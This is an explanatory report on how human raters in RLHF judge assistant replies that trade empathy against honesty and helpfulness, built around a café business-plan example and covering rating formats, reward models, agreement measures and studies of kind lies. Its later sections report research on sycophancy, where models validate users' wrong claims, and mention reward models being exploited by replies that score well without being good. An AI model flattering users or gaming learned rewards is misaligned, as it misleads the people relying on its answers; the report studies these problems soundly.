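# How human raters judge AI replies that trade empathy, honesty and helpfulness against one another

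## What raters are asked to do and how their answers train a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, which alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. One part of that phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to write replies that the second one scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF alongside two other techniques: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format by example, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Human comparisons cover what a program cannot check, which Lambert describes as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

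How an assistant should talk to somebody in trouble is one such question. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to stop overthinking it. A warmer one calls the stress normal and suggests a single practice run and some rest. The choice is easy because the warmer reply also gives better advice.

From here on, this report uses a harder case. A user has just lost their job and plans to put their savings into a café. They estimate that the rent would be $4,500 a month and that the café would probably take in $4,000. They ask the assistant what it thinks. Reply A warmly praises the user's courage, mentions that plenty of people have built something good after a layoff, and wishes them luck. Reply B says bluntly that the rent is higher than the revenue, so the plan loses money every month and the user should drop it. Reply C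 acknowledges that losing a job is hard, points out that the rent alone would be more than the café earns, and suggests looking for a cheaper site before putting any savings in.

A rater choosing between A and B faces a value conflict, because A is more empathetic and B is more honest. C mostly removes the conflict, but the rater can choose it only if it is shown.

### Forms of judgement

Most often, a rater, whom many papers call an annotator or labeller, sees one prompt with two replies and picks the better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) calls this pairwise choice the base method and states the assumption behind it, that such choices can serve as a basis of human values. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early project at the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) simply asked raters to pick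 the more helpful and honest of two replies.

Projects differ in whether raters may decline to pick a winner. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters compared pairs of research reports and had to pick a winner every time. At least three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, gave participants a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

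Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some comparisons still ended in ties because the team averaged three votes for each and rounded the result, so +1, +1 and −1 became 0. NVIDIA published the tied comparisons but did not train its reward models on them.

Raters can also rank several replies at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant model, using rankings of four to nine replies. A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four replies yield six and nine yield thirty-six. The raters first scored each reply from 1 to 7. OpenAI encouraged ties between replies of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training.

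When raters give scores, they judge each reply on its own. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) converted those scores into preferences by subtracting one reply's score from the other's, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

Finally, each attribute can get its own verdict. In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) recorded a separate winner for each of five attributes, including empathy and truthfulness. Existing models supplied those labels, though, and the team left near-ties out of the training loss.

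For replies A and B, the forms preserve quite different amounts of what a rater thought:

| Form | A possible entry | Missing from the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | B | How close it was, and why |
| Choice with strength | B slightly better | Why |
| Ranking, with C included | C, then B, then A | The size of each gap, and why |
| Overall scores | A: 3, B: 4 | Which quality earned the points |
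| Score per attribute | A: empathy 5, honesty 2; B: empathy 2, honesty 5 | Which reply the rater would pick overall |

### From labels to a trained model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, the assistant learned to imitate replies that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts. Second, OpenAI used raters' rankings of replies to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a reply instead of a next word. Third, the assistant wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version, because a model optimized hard enough for a learned score will produce replies that score well without being good.

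The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives for standard RLHF, with r(C) as the reward model's score for reply C, it reads:

P(C preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(C) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose C over A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

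Training penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the rater's choice. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked C. If the rater picked A, it is 1.31, and the training step raises A's score relative to C's. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict raters' choices. When raters disagree about a pair, their votes pull its two scores closer together. In Anthropic's next project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the resulting probabilities against raters' choices and found that they matched very well for a model trained on helpfulness data alone.

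Each reply gets a single number. If one rater prefers B to A because they value B's candour over A's warmth, and another prefers B because it is shorter, the reward model receives the same training signal from both. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list the pipeline's unstated assumptions: each rater has a preference between the replies, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree.

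### What the attributes mean

In this report, empathy means recognising the user's feelings and responding to them with care. Banerjee and colleagues use the American Psychological Association's dictionary definition, which is understanding another person from that person's own frame of reference. Raters can't observe this state of mind because they see only text, so in practice they judge whether the words fit what the user is going through.

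Honesty means saying what the model takes to be true, expressing its uncertainty, and not misleading by omission. Truthfulness is narrower and means only that the statements are accurate. OpenAI's team measured truthfulness because measuring honesty would have required comparing a reply with the model's beliefs, which they had no way to read.

Everything in reply A can be accurate, since people do build good things after a layoff, but it still misleads the user by leaving out the rent. A blunt reply can also fall short of honesty. Askell and colleagues count calibration as part of honesty, so a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If the user's revenue figure is a rough guess, reply B's flat certainty overstates what anyone knows.

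Helpfulness is serving the user's need, which raters variously read as being informative, supportive or actionable.

These attributes overlap, and developers have divided them differently. Askell and colleagues put sensitivity under helpfulness, while OpenAI listed kindness and respect under harmlessness, its heading for not hurting people, property or institutions. Neither gave empathy its own heading. Askell and colleagues also argue that honesty follows in principle from helpfulness and harmlessness, because people value not being deceived, and that they list it separately only because it deserves particular attention. On that view, a clash between honesty and kindness towards a single user is superficial, since one consistent idea of the user's interest would settle it. That may be right, but a rater comparing A and B still has to work out what that interest is.

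### How developers have instructed raters

The standard of "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from the 2021 Anthropic paper, which acknowledged that the best behaviour would be a compromise between the three. One of its examples of conflict is similar to the café case: an assistant that is always honest with someone will sometimes hurt their feelings.

For their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, raters chatted with the model, asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data would make up for light checking.

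The longer instructions said that helping a user who describes a difficult personal situation might involve empathy and understanding, while a user with a practical request just wants a concise answer. The café user's message does both. The instructions also told raters never to reward a falsehood, and to press a button near the middle of the scale if two replies seemed equally good. Anthropic then kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available, so the training data excluded cases where a rater was torn and pressed the middle. The team did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced them with a model's judgements for harmlessness.

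OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The team said that prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in training would have required hard design decisions, notably about when a model should refuse, and left those for later.

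The instructions OpenAI gave raters for evaluating the finished assistant include a rule for trade-offs. Raters were to favour the more truthful and harmless reply unless the other was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern anything high-stakes, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. A plan that risks someone's savings after a layoff plausibly counts as high-stakes, which would put B above A. The reward model learned from rankings made under a different priority, which could have led a rater who thought the user mainly needed encouragement to put A first.

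Lambert notes that much of the leading work at the largest companies is not public. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though strong models can do some of that work.

NVIDIA's guidelines are the most detailed recent public example. More than 6,400 raters took part, and three to five of them judged each of about 40,000 comparisons. They scored replies for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, but had no scale for empathy. They would not have rated the café question in any case, because NVIDIA told them to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Its examples of such requests include which stock to buy and what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the conversations in which warmth and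 candour are most likely to conflict.

Recent projects also disagree on whether to give raters a rule for weighing qualities against one another. The DeepResearch guidelines set no fixed weights, because the team wanted to capture how people trade qualities off unprompted. NVIDIA steered its raters towards substance, which appears to have affected the reasons they gave. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that when a language model sorted the raters' written reasons, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own attributes, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views. The raters wrote these reasons under NVIDIA's guidance, and the reasons may not cover everything that influenced their judgments.

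### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the share of comparisons on which two of them pick the same reply. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so both figures show less agreement than they seem to.

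Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 70 of 100 comparisons and each picks the warmer reply half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. If both pick the warmer reply 80% of the time out of habit, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.06, even though they still agree on 70 comparisons. A weighted kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" than to one between slight preferences in opposite directions.

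Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works with any number of raters, missing answers and different kinds of scale. The intraclass correlation, which is for numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. If every rater gives A a 5 for empathy and B a 1, the correlation is close to 1.

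On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means that raters agree less than expected by chance or, for the intraclass correlation, that scores for the same reply differ more than expected by chance.

Raters with a low kappa may still be careful. If one rater always picks the warmer reply and another always picks the franker one, they never agree on value conflicts. When the replies appear in random order, the kappa for their left-or-right choices is −1, even though each rater is perfectly consistent. In a large pool split evenly between the two types, random pairs of raters agree half the time and kappa is 0, as it would be if they flipped coins.

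Published agreement figures depend heavily on how researchers filter the answers first. *Diverging Preferences* found a weighted kappa of 0.268 in one preference dataset and 0.389 in another, HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after keeping the three votes per comparison that agree most and discarding comparisons where even those lie more than two points apart. For example, if five raters compare A with B and enter −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour A, only the first three votes are kept. They average −2 after rounding, so the dataset records A as the better reply, and the two votes for B count towards neither the label nor the agreement statistic. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

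Raters do not always agree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one reply much better.

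## How a rater turns several qualities into one choice

A rater who has to choose one reply must combine everything they noticed about each. The simplest model is a weighted sum, in which the rater scores each reply on each attribute, multiplies each score by the weight they give that attribute, adds up the results and picks the reply with the highest total.

Suppose Ines and Paul both rate the café replies and give them the same scores, from 1 to 5, on each quality. Ines gives empathy 60% of the weight, and honesty and helpfulness 20% each. Paul gives empathy 20%, honesty 50% and helpfulness 30%.

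| Reply | Empathy | Honesty | Helpfulness | Ines's total | Paul's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (warm praise) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| B (blunt warning) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| C (kind warning with a suggestion) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Ines picks A and Paul picks B when they see only those two replies. If C is also available, both pick C, so their choices no longer distinguish the two raters. A rater would have to put more than 75% of their weight on empathy to prefer A to C.

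We can infer little about a rater's weights from the label alone. Nobody who votes for B puts more than half of their weight on empathy, but raters with many different weights choose it. Paul picks B for its candour. Ruth, who puts 70% on helpfulness, 20% on empathy and 10% on honesty, also picks B, by 3.0 to 1.9, because she thinks a warning is more useful than good wishes.

Raters can also use the same weights but give different scores. A rater who gives empathy a weight of 40% and honesty and helpfulness 30% each picks B by 3.2 to 2.9. Another rater with the same weights might think a newly unemployed user most needs encouragement, and so give A a 4 for helpfulness instead of a 1. That raises A's total to 3.8 and reverses the choice. A clearer definition of helpfulness could settle this kind of disagreement, but not the one between Ines and Paul, who already agree on what each reply is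 like.

Real raters also don't always make the same choice when they compare the same two replies. If we use these totals as the reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, Ines picks A over B about 69% of the time and Paul picks B about 82% of the time.

A weighted sum assumes that enough warmth can make up for a lack of honesty. Anthropic's rule against rewarding falsehoods is instead a veto, and the weights in OpenAI's evaluation rule depended on the stakes. A fixed list of weights, or preference vector, is therefore a simplification, but it is convenient, and some methods use it as a steering input.

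### Which principles prevail in real comparisons

To estimate weights from real data, researchers need many comparisons and a separate verdict on each quality. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried this on two publicly available safety datasets in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They borrow the word "discretion" from law, where it means a judge's freedom to decide when principles conflict or don't settle a case. In their opening example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The best reply might be a frightening list of possible illnesses if the rater puts accuracy first, an instruction to see a doctor if referral to experts comes first, or an assurance that the user is healthy if calming the patient comes first.

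Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it. The team used 21 starter statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project for drawing up such principles with public input. The statements include being as helpful as possible, avoiding harm, protecting free speech, and giving information only when very confident that it is valid. The last of these is the closest to honesty. None of the statements requires empathy, although one prohibits threats and aggression.

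For each pair of replies, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, with the option to choose neither. The team calls this judge an oracle because they treat its verdicts as correct. They asked each question with the replies in both orders and excluded the cases where the order changed the answer (0.7% in one dataset and 3% in the other).

The verdicts put every pair into one of three groups:

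- **Consensus:** at least one principle points to one reply and none points to the other. With the three attributes in the table as principles, B against C is a consensus for C, which is as honest as B and better on the other two.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles point to different replies, as with A and B.
- **Indifference:** no principle points either way, as might happen with two versions of C that differ only by a comma.

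Buyl and colleagues then examined the raters' choices. Their first measure, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater picked the reply that no principle supports. Their second, supremacy, is the share of pairs in which the rater sided with one principle over another, counting only pairs where the two support different replies.

The team fitted a priority weight for each principle to the supremacy figures, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. If raters side with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 73 of 100 conflicts, the gap between the two weights should be about 1. The team chose the set of weights that best matches all the pairings together, much as chess ratings summarise many games.

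The team applied these measures to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF (the public release of Anthropic's early comparisons) and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF (a Peking University dataset). The principles conflicted in only about 15 to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human label contradicted it 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

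When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, the ones that prevailed most often were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. This is roughly what one would expect, since Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm. No principle won all of its conflicts, so none worked as a veto in practice.

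PKU-SafeRLHF shows more clearly how instructions affect the weight raters give each principle, because it labels overall preference, helpfulness and safety separately. About 26% of pairs of principles had a different order of priority in the overall preferences than in the helpfulness labels, and about 32% had a different order than in the safety labels. This makes it fairly clear that raters weigh principles differently when the question changes. Each figure is uncertain by around four percentage points, so overall preference may not be closer to helpfulness than to safety.

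These priority weights differ somewhat from the weights that Ines and Paul use. In one HH-RLHF example, a user says that some people being rich and others poor is just the way things are. The human-preferred reply distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and GPT-4o judged it better on five principles, including human equality and support for marginalised groups. It judged the rejected reply better only on avoiding professional advice. The rater's single choice counts as a win for all five principles, even if the rater cared about just one of them or liked the fuller answer. The measure also counts a slight advantage on a principle as much as a large one.

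A more serious problem is that GPT-4o supplies the verdicts on each principle and is also one of the models whose overall choices the team compares with those of people. It went against the consensus in only 0.65% of cases on HH-RLHF and 0.93% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 9.3% and 6.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% and 7.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Buyl and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low figures to its bias towards its own verdicts, so the figures are not evidence that it follows principles better than the other models.

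The human figures also depend on GPT-4o. When its verdicts favor the wrong reply, a person who picks the right one is counted as arbitrary. Assuming GPT-4o's mistakes are unrelated to people's, the true human rate behind the 28.9% is about 24% if the consensus is wrong in 10% of pairs, and about 15% if it is wrong in 20%. Claude's and DeepSeek's disagreements with the consensus suggest errors on this scale are plausible, though these models were judging overall quality and could be wrong themselves. Having people judge a sample of pairs principle by principle would give a better estimate.

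Two other features of the measure make people look worse. The models could decline to choose, and the measure excludes those pairs, but the human labels include a choice even when the replies were nearly equal. Raters who change their minds on a second look, as some did in the memory study, would also sometimes disagree with a consensus for that reason alone.

"Arbitrary" here means only that the 21 principles don't explain the choice. A consensus can consist of a single principle. If the only principle that separates two replies is the one against posing as a professional, a rater's choice counts as arbitrary when they pick the reply this principle disfavors because that reply is kinder. These results don't show how raters weigh empathy against honesty, although the method could measure this with a suitable list of principles.

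### Trading truth against usefulness

People often round the time to the nearest five minutes, but they give the exact time to somebody setting a watch (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*). The rounded answer is usually false, strictly speaking, but does no harm. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) earlier designed a game that measures how people make this kind of trade-off, described in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*.

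In the game, called a signalling bandit, the participant is a guide who helps a tourist choose a mushroom. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and pattern. For example, green might be worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. Only the guide knows these values. Before the tourist picks one of three mushrooms, the guide can make one statement, such as "Spots are worth +1". The guide has 30 statements to choose from, because each of the six features can be paired with any of five values.

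This setup separates truth from usefulness. "Green is worth +2" is true but useless if none of the three mushrooms is green. "Spots are worth +2" is false, but it helps if the spotted mushroom is the best one.

The model of the guide is another weighted sum:

value of a statement = λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Usefulness is the average value of what the tourist would pick after hearing the statement. A guide with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about usefulness.

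Take a patch with a red spotted mushroom worth +1, a red solid one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. Suppose that the tourist believes the guide, assumes that every other feature is worth 0, and picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to e raised to its apparent value. Four possible statements then compare as follows:

| Statement | True? | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green is worth +2 | Yes | −0.67 |
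| Spots are worth +1 | Yes | −0.06 |
| Blue is worth −2 | Yes | 0.28 |
| Spots are worth +2 | No | 0.47 |

If the guide can talk only about spots, they will exaggerate only if their λ is above about 0.79. If they can also warn the tourist about blue, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because a true statement is now nearly as useful as the false one. Similarly, in the café case, Reply C is both honest and kind, so only a rater with extreme weights has a reason to choose A.

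Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, participants chose freely among the 30 statements, and they pursued truth and usefulness together. In the second, which used cases where truth and usefulness conflicted, each participant saw a statement and indicated whether they would make it or stay silent. Participants made a graded trade-off, becoming more willing to endorse a false statement as its usefulness rose, rather than following a rule such as "never say anything false".

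Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a computer implementation of the model, lists the values of λ that best fit each group:

| Instruction to participants | Free choice of statement | One statement or silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| No preference stated | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favour usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Instructions clearly make a big difference. OpenAI's instructions set different priorities for its training labels and its final evaluations. If raters respond to instructions as these guides did, the two sets of judgments reflect quite different weights, even where the same people made them.

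The available options also seem to matter. Without a bias towards either goal, people put more weight on usefulness when they couldn't search for a statement that was both true and useful. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the exact gap between 0.55 and 0.75 may not mean much. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that weights estimated from comparisons of A with B would predict choices in a dataset that also includes replies like C.

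Liu and colleagues had seven language models from 2023 play the guide. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest. With free choice, the RLHF version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, made true statements 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the version without RLHF. For Meta's Llama 2, RLHF raised the share from 41% to 59%. Both models also became more useful, which suggests that training on human preferences need not sacrifice truth or usefulness when a reply can have both. Asking the RLHF version of Mixtral to reason before answering made it more useful but cut its share of true statements to 57%.

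When the only choice was between making a given statement and staying silent, the stronger OpenAI models were much stricter about truth than people. GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning before it answered, had a λ of 0.06 with a neutral prompt, compared with 0.75 for people with neutral instructions. It reached 0.75 only when instructed that truth didn't matter. This may be because raters hold an assistant to a higher standard than they hold themselves, but the companies' instructions to raters or other parts of training could have had the same effect.

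The game defines honesty narrowly. "Spots are worth +1" counts as fully honest even when the only spotted mushroom is blue and the statement steers the tourist towards a bad choice. Reply A misleads in the same way, but by this definition it would be honest and merely unhelpful. The tourist also has no feelings for the guide to protect, so the game doesn't measure how people weigh kindness.

### What people think of kind lies

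Psychologists have studied conflicts between kindness and honesty through prosocial lies, which are false statements told to benefit the listener. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) began with a game between a Sender and a Receiver. The Sender learned that a randomly drawn number was 4, then told the Receiver either that number or a false one. The Receiver, who had no other information, had to guess the number. A correct guess paid the Sender $2 and the Receiver nothing, while a wrong guess paid the Sender $1.75 and the Receiver $1. The Sender could therefore give up 25 cents to earn the Receiver a dollar by lying.

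Each of 196 participants learned what one Sender had done and rated that person from 1 to 7:

| The Sender | Moral character | Benevolence | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lied to help the Receiver | 5.03 | 5.36 | 3.50 |
| Told the truth and kept more money | 4.30 | 3.98 | 5.06 |

Participants recognised that the liar was less honest but still judged them the more moral of the two. Their moral judgments followed benevolence, as Ines's choice follows empathy. Ratings of moral character correlated at 0.77 with ratings of benevolence but only 0.24 with ratings of honesty. These figures are not general weights, because this experiment deliberately set the two qualities against each other. In the paper's other two experiments, moral character and honesty correlated at 0.72 and 0.64.

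The truth-teller in this game was also selfish, so participants may have been punishing greed. The two later experiments partly address this. One separated intentions from outcomes and found that the liar's intentions strongly affected moral judgements, while the lie's outcome did not. In the other, participants judged lies that helped nobody to be immoral and lies that helped the other person to be moral, whether or not the lie left the liar worse off.

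A follow-up, *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), tested whether people also trust a kind liar. It used the trust game, in which one player can pass money to another, the money grows, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants put more trust in a partner who had lied for their benefit than in one who had told a selfish truth. This held when they had only watched the partner lie to someone else. When the researchers varied intentions and deception independently, deception itself had no effect on this kind of trust.

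The result changed when trust meant believing what somebody says. In a new game, participants decided whether to rely on another player's statement or verify it, and prosocial lies made them less willing to rely on it. Prosocial lies can thus make a person seem better-intentioned but less reliable. Somebody who asks an assistant whether a café can cover its rent mostly needs to be able to trust that the answer is accurate, but a rater who picks the reply that seems to care more about the user may be rewarding apparent good intentions instead.

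People approve of only some well-meant lies. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research that Levine published in 2022 on when people consider lying ethical. Participants approved more when they thought the truth had little value and would do a lot of harm. Many accepted lies to people who were emotionally fragile or near death, and lies about things the listener couldn't control. They said they would value such lies whether they were telling them or hearing them.

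By these standards, the café user is a mixed case. They have just lost their job and may be fragile, which favours reassurance. But they still have their savings and can change the plan, so the truth is very useful to them. If they had already opened the café and lost the money, the case for leaving out the arithmetic would be much stronger. A rater who ignores timing and always prefers the gentler reply would depart from the standards Levine's participants described.

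### How far this applies to an assistant's reply

Participants in the experiments on lying were judging people, and they cared a lot about those people's intentions. The Sender who gave up 25 cents offered some evidence of goodwill. A rater sees only text, and warm words from a language model involve no such sacrifice. If raters respond to A's warmth as they would to a friend's, they are inferring good intentions from wording alone.

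Participants also knew that the Sender had lied and exactly what the lie was worth to the Receiver, while raters often know neither. A rater may pick A because they overlooked the rent or because they decided that kindness matters more than honesty in this case. The label is the same either way, so a preference for A is weaker evidence about values than the ratings in the Sender experiment.

However, each participant in that experiment judged only one Sender, while raters usually see two replies together. B's calculation makes A's omission much easier to spot. Seeing replies side by side might therefore lead raters to favour honesty more than the research on kind lies suggests. Experiments on validating replies can test this directly.

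*Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) criticises research on well-meant lies for looking only at single acts. Raters also judge one reply at a time, but training turns their choices into a general habit, and Buyl and colleagues note that a deployed model can repeat such a judgement across millions of interactions. A friend's reassurance about one café may do little damage, but if an assistant praises every business plan, its praise is useless even to people whose plans are good. The mushroom guide faces a small version of this problem, since a tourist who believes spots are worth +2 may choose badly at the next patch. A rater comparing two replies to one user is unlikely to consider these later effects unless the instructions mention them.

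## Whether raters favour warmth and agreement over honesty

Reply A in the café case is warm, but it contains no criticism of a losing plan. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the reply should correct or qualify what the user said. Several teams have studied whether human raters reward sycophancy. Their findings differ, partly because few of them measured agreement separately from other qualities that make a reply feel kind.

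### Tone, acknowledgement and agreement

A reply has a warm tone if its wording is friendly, informal or complimentary. It acknowledges feelings if it recognises what the user is going through, as reply C does by saying that losing a job is hard. It agrees if it endorses what the user claims, plans or believes about themselves. Of the three, only agreement has to conflict with honesty, and only when the user is wrong. Praise is a borderline case, because calling somebody's plan brilliant is friendly but also makes a claim about the plan.

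Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give an example of a reply that is sympathetic without agreeing. The user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter fell ill, and the user wants to wreck the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The good reply expresses sorrow about the daughter and says the anger makes sense. It then distinguishes warning other tenants from posting fake reviews, and suggests one honest, documented review and a report to the housing authorities. The researchers class this reply as a strong challenge, their least agreeable category.

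An AI can also agree with a user without being warm. If a user asks how vaccines cause autism, the AI might reply coolly that the science is complex and still debated. This is sycophantic because it doesn't correct the user's false premise.

Training can easily blur the distinction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to be warm became less accurate and more sycophantic. They produced a smaller effect of the same kind using automated judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness.

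### Matching the user's beliefs

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a weighted sum like the one Ines and Paul use, but worked backwards from raters' choices to the weights:

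P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from training. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what was predictable.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points, so between two otherwise equal replies, they would choose the one closer to the user's view about 56% of the time at most. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. If it carried the same weight, they would be no more likely to prefer a reply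 that pleased the user by being less truthful.

In a separate test, people tended to prefer a truthful correction to a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake, but not reliably. As the team selected replies more strongly for high scores from the Claude 2 preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

This was good evidence that raters to some extent reward replies for matching the user, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. The regression controls for truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but many of the beliefs and preferences that users express are matters of taste or are correct. A vegetarian recipe matches the preferences of a user who asked for one, and raters shouldn't mark it down for that.

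### Checking whether the user is right

Raters can pick agreeing replies more often overall without preferring them when the user is wrong. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of replies, each with one reply that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. In 80 pairs the user is right, and raters pick the agreeing reply 70% of the time. In the other 20 the user is wrong, and raters pick the agreeing reply half the time. Overall, they pick the agreeing reply in 66 of the 100 pairs, which could be mistaken for a preference for flattery.

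Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, published a study in October 2026 that separates these cases. They used three datasets:

- **HH-RLHF**, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.
- **Chatbot Arena**, an open platform where users vote between two replies, usually from different models.
- **Community Alignment**, where people in five countries chose among four replies, and which its creators designed for studying diverse values.

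The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, leaving 41,783. They then split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, graded the replies. It first classified each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else could verify. It then scored how the reply treated the claim, from 0 (strong challenge) through soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission of the problem and implicit validation to 6 (explicit validation).

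On this scale, reply A would score near the top, and B and C would both score at or near the bottom. A rater who picks C over A has picked the less agreeable reply, even if they like its kindness. The scale measures the position a reply takes, so it would not detect a preference for warmth alone.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable reply chosen, leaving out equal pairs |
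| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

"Equal" means the grader gave both replies the same score, not that the rater was undecided. It was the most common outcome in every dataset.

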